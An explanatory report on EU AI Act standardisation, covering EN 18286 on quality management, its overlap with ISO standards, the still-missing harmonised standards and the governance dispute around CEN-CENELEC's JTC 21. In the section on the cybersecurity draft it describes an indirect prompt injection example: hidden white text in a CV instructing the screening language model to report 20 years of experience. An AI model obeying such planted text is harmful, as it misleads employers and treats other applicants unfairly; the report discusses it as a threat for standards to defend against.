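Many of the apparent matches between EN 18286 and the two ISO standards are real. All three standards have clauses on planning, management's role and the review of results. The draft of EN 18286 also copies one requirement word for word from ISO/IEC 42001, on documenting faults and their correction.

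For other clauses, only the headings match. The draft's ISO 9001 table pairs EN 18286's clause on communication with ISO 9001's clause on customer communication. The hiring firm could satisfy the ISO 9001 clause with an excellent help desk for employers, but fail the EN 18286 clause because nobody there knows how to answer a market surveillance authority. Similarly, a management policy devoted to customer satisfaction doesn't commit the firm to protecting applicants.

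Neither older standard has a counterpart for the compliance strategy, and the draft's tables also list none for anything in clause 9, which includes suppliers, monitoring after the sale and serious incidents. The tables are slightly wrong about clause 9, since it contains the requirement copied from ISO/IEC 42001. They help with finding related clauses, but a company still has to compare the actual requirements. The ISO 9001 table also refers to the 2015 edition, which ISO has since replaced.

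### What a certified company can reuse

If the hiring firm already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it could keep much of its management system. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap as high for management responsibility, planning, resources, documents and reviews, and as weakest for controls on individual products. This is their own judgement, but it is consistent with the texts. The firm could keep using its training records, document approval system and regular management meetings. It could also keep its internal audits, although the draft of EN 18286 has no separate clause for them.

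The firm would have to rewrite some documents. Its AI policy would have to include a commitment to meet legal requirements, and the scope would have to name the AI systems that the quality management system covers. The firm could use its impact assessment as a starting point for the risk management that Article 9 requires, but would have to add tests and measures to reduce the risks it found.

Other parts would be new:

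- a strategy for complying with the Act;
- testable requirements for each product, with limits for accepting test results;
- data procedures, where the firm had left out the relevant controls or they fall short;
- technical documentation and instructions for use;
- monitoring of each product after the sale;
- procedures for dealing with authorities and reporting serious incidents.

Naderi and colleagues say that this is not additional bureaucracy. A firm of 40 people may still see it that way, although the Act requires most of it whether or not the firm follows EN 18286. A company with only an ISO 9001 certificate has more work to do. It usually has sound procedures for design and suppliers, but ISO 9001 has nothing specific on training data.

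The firm could also do without the presumption of conformity, keep ISO/IEC 42001 and fill the gaps with its own procedures. It can't rely on the certificate alone, because Article 17 requires a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, and the firm would not have one.

Companies should read the sales material for certificates with care. One of the BSI slides states that every provider or deployer (an organisation that uses the system) of a high-risk system must undergo an outside conformity assessment. This is wrong, since providers of hiring software do their own assessment and employers who use the software don't have to do one.

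### Medical device makers and banks

Article 17(3) lets the maker of the tumour-detection software extend its existing quality system instead of running a second one. That system is probably based on EN ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices. The draft of EN 18286 uses this case as an example and recommends building the draft's requirements into the existing processes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also interprets the draft as permitting integration.

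A medical device maker may find EN 18286 easier to meet than a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025), a paper on AI that inspects medical devices, explains that device makers assess risk under EN ISO 14971, which comes from product safety, whereas the international guidance on AI risk comes from enterprise risk management. EN 18286 also takes the product safety approach. The maker already asks how a product might injure someone, and designs, tests and monitors each product accordingly.

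A medical device maker that follows EN ISO 13485 still has to cover fundamental rights and add the AI-specific procedures. Scan software might find 92% of tumours overall but far fewer in an ethnic minority that hardly appears in the training data. The maker therefore needs procedures for checking where its data comes from and whether results differ between groups. For these additions, the relevant clauses of EN 18286 can give it a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, which EN ISO 13485 can't. *Navigating the EU AI Act* predicts that one or both of the medical standards will need revision to fit better with standards on AI risk.

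Banks get more relief. Under Article 17(4), a financial institution that complies with the governance rules in EU financial law counts as having met the requirement for a quality management system, except for three of the thirteen points: risk management, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents. A bank that develops its own loan-approval software must set up those three. For the other ten it can rely on its existing governance, though the Act requires harmonised standards to be "taken into account", without specifying to what extent. A cautious bank would therefore at least compare its procedures with EN 18286. A start-up that sells the same kind of software to banks but isn't itself a regulated financial institution gets no such relief.

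This exemption is hard to reconcile with the reasons for rejecting ISO/IEC 42001. Financial governance rules exist largely to keep banks sound, and a wrongly refused loan may matter as little to a bank as the large-print CVs do to the hiring firm. The legislators partly addressed this by excluding risk management from the exemption, and the bank's software must still meet Articles 9 to 15. But they let banks rely on financial governance rules for testing and data procedures, even though the Commission would not accept an international AI standard with a similar weakness.

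### The case for an international standard

A company that sells hiring software in Europe, Canada and Japan would rather have one management system and one audit than several. ISO/IEC 42001 suits it well. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) argues that companies can add an AI management system to existing ones for quality or information security with little effort. But the paper also acknowledges, citing earlier work by JRC researchers, that the international standards don't directly address the Act's specific requirements.

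Timing was another argument. ISO/IEC 42001 came out 16 months before the Commission's first deadline, while JTC 21 approved the project for its own standard only in October 2024, according to Smith.

The European Commission says in its FAQ that it prefers international standards where they fit. CEN can adopt international standards in full under an agreement with ISO. But the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match those of the quality management system in the Act, so the Commission asked for a new standard focused on compliance.

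The European bodies could also have adapted ISO/IEC 42001. They would have had to change its definition of risk, make its optional controls compulsory and add most of clauses 8 and 9 of EN 18286. Little of the original would have remained except the management clauses. For medical devices, they kept the international standard, ISO 13485, and added annexes that relate it to EU law, but ISO had written that standard for regulatory purposes. The JRC suggested in 2024 that a new standard could draw on the useful parts of ISO/IEC 42001, and JTC 21 did roughly that. Companies selling worldwide will therefore often need to satisfy both standards, though they can use a single set of documents wherever the requirements overlap.

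## Which standards are still missing, and what can companies use meanwhile?

The Commission asked for standards in nine areas besides quality management, and all of those standards were still in development in late October 2026, according to the European Parliament. Until the Commission cites some of them, the hiring firm has to prove compliance with almost every requirement in Articles 9 to 15 without a presumption of conformity.

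### Where the ten areas stand

The provisions in the table come from the European Commission's standardisation request, and most of the draft numbers come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Standards bodies and shops listed the stages shown between June and November 2026. "prEN" marks a draft.

| Area | Provision of the Act | Standard or draft | Latest stage |
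|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 9 | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry; German comment period ended on 11 November |
| Datasets | Article 10 | prEN 18284 (datasets) and prEN 18283 (bias) | Datasets: in development. Bias: German draft edition dated November 2026 |
| Logging | Article 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to public enquiry on 28 May |
| Transparency | Article 13 | prEN 18229-2 | German draft edition dated January 2027 |
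| Human oversight | Article 14 | prEN 18229-3 | Public enquiry; German comment period ended on 7 October |
| Accuracy | Article 15(3) | prEN 18229-4 | In development |
| Robustness | Article 15(4) | prEN 18229-5 | In development; German project began on 4 August |
| Cybersecurity | Article 15(5) | prEN 18282 | Sent to public enquiry on 7 May |
| Quality management | Article 17 | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October |
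| Conformity assessment | Article 43 | prEN 18285 | In development |

National bodies collect comments on their own schedules. Finland took comments on the risk management draft from 10 May to 9 July, according to SFS's *prEN 18228* (2026). Germany began only in September, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a page by the German standards body DIN.

EN 18286 took 50 weeks from the start of its enquiry to its citation, including the failed vote. At that pace, the Commission would cite the risk management and cybersecurity standards in the spring of 2027. A draft would have to enter its enquiry by mid-December 2026 to be ready when the rules for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027. The robustness standard will probably miss that date, since DIN lists a project for it but no draft. But the experts already have something to build on, and they could save some time by skipping the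 formal vote.

The official forecasts are a little more hopeful for cybersecurity, but less so for logging. In June, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gave 12 January 2027 as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard, and its *prEN 18229-1* gave 30 May 2027 for the logging standard. The logging date may be too early, because that draft reached its enquiry 15 months after the due date on the same page. If the standards bodies meet the forecast and the Commission takes as long to cite the logging standard as it did to cite EN 18286, the standard would have legal effect only in mid-August 2027, leaving providers three and a half months to adapt their software.

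Companies also need to check the part numbers of the standards they cite, because JTC 21 has split the 18229 series from two parts into five. One of the original parts covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and the other covered accuracy and robustness. DIN's page for the second part, *AI trustworthiness framework*, still had the title "Accuracy and robustness" in November, above a summary about transparency. A compliance strategy written in 2025 that cites "prEN 18229-1" on human oversight now refers to the wrong document.

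### The request expires in February 2027

The Commission's standardisation request expires on 28 February 2027, three months before the forecast date for the logging standard. A harmonised standard has to be based on a request, so it's doubtful whether the Commission could cite one that CEN and CENELEC finish after the request expires.

The Commission will most likely extend the request or replace it, as it did in 2025, though when is unclear. It has to prepare a further request anyway, for the standards on AI in regulated products that the amended Article 40 calls for. The expiry doesn't affect EN 18286, which the Commission has already cited.

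### What the missing standards would add

EN 18286 requires the hiring firm to have a risk management system, test its software against limits and control its data. But it contains little guidance on how to judge a risk, which kind of error to measure or how closely the training data must resemble real applicants. The other standards are supposed to provide that guidance.

The risk management draft is the most important of them, because the firm needs to know its risks before it can decide what to test or log. Under CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the firm first sets criteria for which risks it will accept. It then identifies hazards, works out how each could lead to harm, and estimates the probability and severity. If a risk doesn't meet the criteria, the firm must reduce it and check that the measure works. It then evaluates the remaining risks individually and together, and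 keeps collecting information after the sale.

The draft also has a hierarchy of risk controls. The Act itself puts better design first, then safeguards, then information and training for users. So the firm should change the software that ranked undated CVs too low, if it can. Warning recruiters in the instructions for use would not be enough.

Setting the criteria early makes it harder for the firm to decide afterwards that whatever its software achieves is acceptable. But the draft requires only that the criteria be objective and "does not specify acceptable risk levels". An annex helps with fundamental rights, where the firm can't simply count injuries as a lift maker can.

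One of the two drafts on data, StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, describes metrics and methods for assessing whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. Suppose 20% of the people who apply through the hiring firm's software are 50 or over, but only 6% of the people in its training data are. The firm could discover this by measuring representativeness, but it would need to check correctness to notice the problem with the label "good applicant".

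The draft standard on bias covers bias in the data and bias from the algorithm's design. Its scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*. This wording is unfortunate, because an employer who prefers young staff may not regard a bias against older applicants as unwanted. The scope also refers to the AI Act, so the experts presumably don't mean to let the employer decide which biases count, but the final text should make that clear. Two documents on data and bias date from 2024, but *Standardised bias?*, an article on the limits of standardisation under the Act, points out that they are technical recommendations and specifications rather than standards.

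The cybersecurity draft is the most specific. CEN-CENELEC lists measures against attackers who tamper with training data or ready-made models, feed the system misleading inputs, extract confidential information or exploit flaws in a model. For each kind of attack, the provider has to consider how to prevent, detect and respond to it, repair the damage and limit the consequences. The draft does not cover ordinary IT security, such as protecting the servers.

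For example, an applicant could add hidden white text to a CV telling the language model to report 20 years of experience. The draft calls this indirect prompt injection. It is probably the easiest attack on the hiring firm's software, since anyone with a word processor can try it. Yet the draft's section on threats to generative AI is only about a page long, while most of the other attacks get two or three.

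Another problem is that the draft adopts the Act's definition of risk but includes a note on "cybersecurity risk" that refers to harm to an organisation. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 partly because of this kind of difference, so its assessors may well object to the note.

The JRC expects the standard to set criteria for testing whether human oversight measures work, with real people where necessary. The hiring firm might have to check whether recruiters notice when the software ranks a strong applicant near the bottom. The JRC also wants the conformity assessment standard to define how competent assessors must be, including those who assess their own company's product, as the hiring firm does.

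The drafts also depend on each other. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the logging draft, incorporates parts of EN 18286, the risk management draft and an international logging standard as requirements. The risk management draft does the same with parts of the logging draft. This makes some sense, since a firm should log the events that its risk analysis shows to be dangerous. But in its request, the Commission told the standards bodies to avoid chains of such references, and if one of the two drafts fails its vote, the other may be delayed.

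### Why one threshold can't fit every use

The Commission's request defines accuracy as the ability of a system to perform the task it was designed for. It warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which usually means the share of correct answers. Suppose a standard nevertheless required every high-risk system to be right in at least 95% of cases. The following figures are invented:

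| | Exam-marking software | Scan software A | Scan software B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 answers, half of them wrong | 1,000 scans, 10 with a tumour | The same 1,000 scans |
| Result | Marks 960 answers correctly | Reports every scan as clear | Finds 9 tumours and raises 60 false alarms |
| Share of correct results | 96% | 99% | 93.9% |
| Meets the 95% limit? | Yes | Yes | No |

The limit is reasonable for marking exams, because a program that marked every answer as right would score 50% and fail. For scans, software that misses every tumour passes under the same limit, while software that finds nine out of ten fails.

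A standard could instead require software to find at least 90% of the cases it is looking for. Scan software B would then pass, and a radiologist could check the 69 scans it flags. But if face recognition software at a railway station raised false alarms at the same rate, about 6%, it would wrongly flag around 6,000 of 100,000 passengers a day.

Bias raises similar problems. A rule that software must select the same share of every age group might be sensible for shortlisting equally qualified applicants, but it would be dangerous for scans, because older patients have more tumours. For robustness, the scan software has to cope with a different scanner and the hiring software with an unusual CV layout, and there is no common scale for comparing these disturbances.

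For these reasons, the JRC concluded that standards may not be able to set metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It expects them instead to set rules for choosing both, and to require evidence that the choice is suitable. More specific standards could then add detail for certain technologies. JTC 21 is working on one for computer vision.

So the hiring firm will probably never find a numeric limit for its software in a harmonised standard. It would still be better off than it is now, because the firm and the authority would use the same method to judge whether its limit was well chosen. Applicants would benefit too, since a provider would find it harder to pick the measure that makes its product look best.

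### Four substitutes and their legal weight

| Substitute | Presumption of conformity? | What it offers the hiring firm |
|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | No | The Commission's reading of the Act |
| Common specifications | Yes, for the requirements they cover | Nothing until the Commission adopts some |
| Drafts and uncited European standards | No | A method close to the one it may later have to use |
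| International standards | No, unless the Commission cites a European version | Methods for testing data, bias and robustness |

The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on which systems are high-risk and on how to apply Articles 8 to 15. Guidelines can answer questions that a technical committee shouldn't, such as whether a tool that only sorts applications into folders is exempt. They don't bind the courts, which ultimately decide what the Act means, but an authority would find it awkward to fine a company for doing what the Commission had recommended.

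The Commission is also preparing a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain organisations must carry out before they use an Annex III system. It is taking comments on a draft until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The template is for users of AI, such as a city council that recruits staff with the hiring firm's software, but the firm can also use it to find out what such customers will ask.

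Common specifications would help companies most, because they give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt them only after the standards bodies have failed to meet a request for standards, for example by refusing it, missing the deadline or not sufficiently addressing fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard for the same requirements, and none expected within a reasonable period.

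CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline, so the Commission could argue that the first condition is met. It could hardly deny that a cybersecurity standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable period, since publication is forecast for January 2027, but it might deny this for robustness.

However, the Commission has good reasons to hold back on common specifications. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it describes the technical content of standards as a matter for the standards bodies, but it would have to decide that content itself if it adopted common specifications. It would then have to repeal them once it cited a standard on the same requirements, so companies might have to adapt twice. Common specifications are also less voluntary than standards, because a provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. But if no draft standard on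 robustness has reached enquiry by the middle of 2027, the Commission should consider common specifications for that area. Article 41 doesn't cover Article 17, so the Commission could not have used common specifications to replace EN 18286.

Drafts have no legal effect, and each carries a warning that it may change without notice. DIN charges at least €173.40 for the risk management draft, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives a price of €105.20 for the one on human oversight. The risk management draft is still worth buying for the hiring firm, because the firm can build its risk management on it now and change the details later. The firm should record which version it used and why, since EN 18286 requires a justification for any method that isn't in a cited standard.

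JTC 21 also plans an overview of how the standards fit together. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* says the planned document will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity.

Companies can already use the published international standards that Portail Qualité lists on data quality, the treatment of bias, the robustness of neural networks and transparency. A firm that follows them must itself show that they are adequate for the Act. ISO/IEC 24970 on logging may be the safest choice once it is finished, because the European logging draft already relies on it. For bias, the firm can use the international standards' measurement methods, but it must still decide which differences between groups are acceptable under EU law.

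### General-purpose AI models

The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. The rules for these models, which have applied since August 2025, require providers to document their models, give information to companies that build on them and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with developing weapons or the loss of human control over a model.

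The European Commission points providers of general-purpose AI models to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead of standards. The Code is voluntary. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but following it gives no presumption of conformity. A provider can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but the Commission can disagree. The difference may be small in practice, because the Commission endorsed the Code and also enforces the Act's rules for these models.

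Parts of the Code resemble a quality management standard. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of one of the Code's commitments, explains that a provider must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. Roughly, some people manage the risk (ownership), others advise and monitor them (support and monitoring), others check independently whether this works (assurance), and the company's leadership supervises it all (oversight). The provider must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

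EN 18286 likewise requires a company to assign responsibilities and provide resources, but its requirements are meant to be audited. The study on the Code aims to establish how providers should interpret the commitment and adds a detailed checklist. If providers need that much help with a single commitment, the Code is probably less precise than a good standard would be.

The Commission has begun to use its powers over these companies. Uuk reports that it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their security and safety practices. In an open letter, three civil society organisations and several researchers and members of the European Parliament called for full enforcement of the Code. They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare about their own models. A harmonised standard with reproducible tests could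 help the EU do this, but the Commission would first have to request one, and experience with high-risk systems suggests the process would take years.

EN 18286 is for providers of high-risk AI systems, so it doesn't fill this gap. The American company that supplies the hiring firm's language model doesn't need a quality management system under Article 17 just for offering the model. If it sold its own hiring tool, it would need one for that tool.

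The hiring firm can't rely on its supplier's signature under the Code to show that its own product complies. The signature is no evidence that the model processes older applicants' CVs as reliably as younger applicants' CVs. But the firm is entitled to information about the model's capabilities and limits, which it can use in its risk management. The missing standards should also help, since the JRC expects them to work for high-risk systems that contain a general-purpose model.

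## Who writes the standards, and to whom are they answerable?

JTC 21, the committee behind EN 18286, had more than 200 registered experts in January 2025, and no public list shows who employs them. National standards bodies appoint these experts and vote on what they write. The European Commission, which doesn't write the text, then decides whether it gets legal effect. Of these groups, only the Commission answers to an elected parliament.

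### How JTC 21 works

Suppose a data scientist at the hiring firm wants to help write the standard on bias. She applies to her country's standards body, which may charge a fee, and joins its national committee on AI. If that committee nominates her, she can take part in JTC 21's working groups, where experts draft the standards. They speak for themselves, not for their countries. A draft moves forward by consensus, which means that no important group keeps opposing it on a point of substance.

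Working Group 2 wrote EN 18286 and is also responsible for the drafts on risk management and conformity assessment. Working Group 1 advises on questions that concern all the standards.

The national standards bodies, not the experts, vote on the finished draft, and the votes of populous countries carry more weight. Since 2022 EU law has reserved the main decisions on requested standards for these bodies, so companies can't vote on them directly. But a company can influence a vote through the national committees that advise the bodies. A multinational with offices in ten member states can ask for a seat on ten of these committees, while the hiring firm has enough staff for one at most.

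Seven officials from the European Commission's digital department have registered as observers, according to the Commission's February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman. They do not draft or vote. Five are from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation.

Under CEN and CENELEC rules, nobody should share the working documents with outsiders. The code of conduct also forbids experts from revealing who said what in a meeting, or who the speaker works for, without consent. The minutes and a list of members are on an online platform that requires a login.

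The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 recommends consulting workers about hiring software but doesn't require it. Someone in Working Group 2 may well have argued for a requirement, but because the group's discussions are secret, a trade union member who reads the draft can't find out whether anyone did, who opposed it or why.

The Commission told critics that anyone can register with a national body and ask to take part, and would then have access to the documents. This helps companies that want to contribute, but a journalist who did the same could read the minutes and would have to keep them confidential.

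### Four organisations with EU funding

EU law recognises four organisations that represent groups with less money or expertise than large companies. The EU subsidises their work on standards of every kind, from toys to AI. The amounts are yearly averages from the European Commission's reply:

| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | EU grants per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million | Chairs Working Group 2 |
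| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Follows the work but seldom joins technical discussions |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness; active in several working groups |

All four may send experts, comment on drafts and hold leadership positions. An SBS representative chaired the group that wrote EN 18286, which suggests that large companies did not run the committee entirely. But a chair has to look for consensus, and the October draft still had no separate rules for small companies.

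The four organisations have no vote, because only national bodies have one. An ANEC expert can spend two years persuading Working Group 2 to adopt a clause and then see it fail in countries where no consumer organisation sits on the national committee. According to the Commission, the four regard their uneven presence at national level as a weakness.

They're also short of time and people. EU funding covers most of their costs, but the Commission's own evaluation of the system found that long procedures, the cost of taking part and a lack of skills still hold them back. The plenary in Copenhagen alone lasted four days, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. Someone then had to read the 1,288 comments on EN 18286. A large software company can give that job to an employee who does little else, while ETUC has €366,000 a year for all its standards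 work.

Groups outside the four also take part, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, the network of Europe's equality bodies; and the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit.

### Two court rulings on the status of standards

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and ceilings had cracked. The builder, James Elliott Construction, blamed crushed rock from its supplier, Irish Asphalt. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for such rock, even though a private body had written it.

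The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard because the standard was part of EU law. The Commission had requested it, supervised the process and published the reference, which gave the text legal effects. The standard remained voluntary, and the Court did not let it settle the builder's contract claim. But the judgment raised expectations of the Commission, which the Court said must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

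The ruling means that judges ultimately decide how to interpret the clauses of EN 18286. If a German and a Spanish court disagree about what the standard requires of a test plan, either can ask the Court of Justice to interpret it. The experts who wrote the clause can explain what they meant, but their explanation isn't binding.

The second case was about access to standards. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org from the United States and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toys and nickel. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies. The EU's General Court agreed with the Commission in 2021, but the Court of Justice overruled it in March 2024, reasoning that people must be able to find out what the law is and that this interest outweighs the income from sales.

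### Can the public read EN 18286 free of charge?

In principle, people can get EN 18286 from the Commission, but only on request. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards once it has cited them, and it has a copy of this one because it assessed it.

Any EU citizen or resident can request the text under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on access to documents. The Commission has an online portal for such requests. It must answer within 15 working days, extendable by another 15 in exceptional cases. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, and after a second refusal can complain to the Ombudsman or go to court. A refusal would be hard to defend after the 2024 judgment.

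Free access on request is more limited than publication. The AI Act is online in all official EU languages, so a rejected job applicant can look up Article 17 in a minute. To read how the standard interprets that article, the applicant may have to wait three weeks or more, or buy a copy. CEN and CENELEC keep the copyright, so the applicant can't put the disclosed text online for others. The standard may also not be available in the applicant's language, since the two bodies' official languages are English, French and German, and other translations depend on the national members.

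A small firm that doesn't want to pay or wait may well work from the free October 2025 draft, but following it gives no presumption of conformity.

The EU could compensate national standards bodies for publishing the standards that support its laws for free. That seems better than asking the public to buy or apply for a text used to help decide whether a company has obeyed the law. The argument against free publication deserves some weight, because these bodies get part of their income from sales and someone has to pay for the committees, but only a small share of standards support EU laws.

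### The complaint of July 2025

Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO), a Brussels organisation that investigates corporate lobbying, began asking the Commission about JTC 21 in December 2024, while finishing a report on the committee. In May 2025 it sent the Commission a research paper in which an outside lawyer argued that standard-setting must follow the rule of law, including transparency and a right to participate. It also asked for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. On 16 July it complained to the Ombudsman.

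CEO relied on the two court rulings. If harmonised standards are part of EU law, it argued, the public should be able to see who writes them and on whose behalf. It also said that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission rejected or sidestepped most of its demands:

| What CEO asked for | The Commission's answer in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the experts' affiliations | It doesn't have them; the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert |
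| Make consultants declare their interests and clients | Rules like those for its own expert groups would be unsuitable |
| Publish minutes and working documents | Disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC |
| Improve the balance of interests | It already pays for participation, requires reports on it and encourages national authorities to join |

Members of the expert groups that advise the Commission on new laws must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission pointed out that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems from JTC 21. It's right that this would be bad, because a committee without anyone who builds AI would write poor standards. But Corporate Europe Observatory also demanded disclosure, and a consultant can name her clients and stay on the committee.

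The commercial argument against publication is also weaker for the list of experts and their employers than for drafts. CEN and CENELEC sell standards, so giving away a nearly finished draft could cost them money, but they don't sell the list.

A better reason for closed minutes is that people compromise more easily when they don't have to defend every remark in public. An engineer may admit in a closed meeting that her company's bias tests work badly, and that may improve the standard. But the committee could protect such remarks and still publish its decisions on contested clauses and the reasons for them, without naming participants.

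In August 2025 the Commission told CEO that its digital department didn't receive agendas and minutes "directly" and held nothing that showed the experts' affiliations. Yet five officials in the AI Office unit can log in to JTC 21's folders, which contain the minutes. The access law covers only documents the Commission holds, and the Commission evidently doesn't count documents it can open on someone else's platform. That may be correct, but it lets officials read the minutes without having to disclose them. CEO could have asked the Commission to reconsider but didn't, so the argument remains untested.

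### Who is in the majority?

CEO and the Commission disagree about a simple fact, namely whether business has a majority in JTC 21. CEO had no official list to work from, so it identified the participants itself and found 143. Euronews reported the number of companies and consultancies in January 2025. The other numbers below follow from CEO's percentages:

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
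| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia | about 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | about 13 | 9% |
| Others | about 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55%. The company group included four people each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon. Together, these four American companies had at least as many people on the committee as all of civil society.

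In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), a letter of 8 January, the European Commission acknowledged that "industry still represents the majority of participants" and called this normal for such technical work. It added that more than 200 experts had registered, so CEO had missed at least 57 of them.

Thirteen months later, the Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account, saying that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It based this on the results of a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness had sent the experts in March 2025.

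The committee can hardly have changed that much between January and March. The difference more likely comes from the word "independents". If the questionnaire let self-employed consultants describe themselves as independents, many of the people CEO counted as business would no longer have counted as business. Moving all 24 consultants in CEO's figures out of the business group would be enough to lower business to 38% and raise everyone else to 62%, with no change in membership.

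Such a consultant's independence depends on who her clients are. A consultant who advises trade unions and one who earns most of her income from a large software company could both have ticked the same box. Requiring consultants to name their clients, as CEO demands, would settle this, and neither side can prove its case without that information.

Both counts have other weaknesses. CEO's is missing 57 experts. If there were exactly 200 experts in total, the share from business could be anywhere from 39%, counting only the 78 business people it found, to 68%, if all 57 missing experts also came from business. The questionnaire relied on what people reported about themselves, and people who care about inclusiveness were probably more willing to respond. The Commission gave no response rate or exact shares, and the results are on the platform that requires a login. It also said in the same answer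 that it holds no official statistics on the subject.

Even an accurate count of members would be a poor measure of influence, because one expert who attends every meeting and edits a draft has more influence than five who only read the e-mails. On the available evidence, business is the largest group and may be a majority. CEO's figures don't support its stronger claim that a few big technology companies dominate, since the four American companies have only about 9% of the members. The claim could still be true of particular drafts, but checking that would require the minutes and editing records.

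CEO also criticised JTC 21 for holding its February 2024 plenary at Microsoft's office in Dublin. The Commission replied that the Irish standards body had chosen the venue and that the next plenary took place at a university in Bath. The choice was unwise for a committee with this reputation, but it is weak evidence of who shaped the texts.

### The Ombudsman's decision

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, can investigate EU institutions but not private associations such as CEN and CENELEC, so her inquiry was about whether the Commission supervises them properly. She opened it on 26 September 2025 with a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In one sentence of its January letter, the Commission had denied responsibility for both what the standards bodies write and how they write it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with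 the Court's demand for detailed monitoring.

In its reply, the Commission conceded that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting, and maintained only that the standards bodies decide the technical content.

By April 2026 the inquiry had narrowed to transparency. In a second letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court had ruled only on finished standards. It had not decided whether the public also has an overriding interest in minutes, agendas and lists of participants. She asked her staff to find out whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

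The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed case 1974/2025/MIK on 25 November 2026 after finding no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to include more of civil society. But she stressed that procedures for designing measures of this importance should be transparent. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions.

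Two days later, the European Ombudsman drew attention to this second part in a statement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Someone who read only that headline could think the Commission had lost.

CEO lost on the main point, and the Ombudsman's suggestions don't bind the Commission. But the Commission will have a good opportunity to follow them when it extends or replaces its expiring standardisation request for AI. It could ask CEN and CENELEC to publish how many experts come from companies, consultancies, universities and civil society, and to have consultants disclose their clients. The two bodies can refuse a request, but they receive EU funding and have good reason to finish the work.

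### Should technical experts decide about fundamental rights?

A more basic objection would remain even if JTC 21 published every document. When the hiring firm sets its 90% limit for shortlisting older applicants, it decides how much disadvantage they have to accept. If a committee wrote that number into a standard, it would make that decision for the whole EU. Critics think legislators and courts should make it instead.

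In *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Galvagna argued that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC can improve their expertise by inviting discrimination lawyers to take part, but that doesn't give anyone a mandate to decide what equal treatment requires.

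In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer organisation BEUC proposes making EU product laws detailed enough that standards bodies have little discretion in interpreting them. It also wants the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of proposals, to make sure that a planned law doesn't hand lawmaking to the standards bodies.

The Commission answered the point about expertise fairly well. Its January 2025 letter said that many more fundamental rights specialists take part than for other product safety laws, and that the Commission follows the work more closely than usual. CEN and CENELEC pointed the Ombudsman to the public enquiry, where anyone can comment, and to their efforts to inform the public, such as a website and the newsletter on inclusiveness, which had about 500 subscribers. But their record is mixed. In October 2025 they promised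 "inclusive" standards in the same statement that announced small drafting groups for the most delayed texts.

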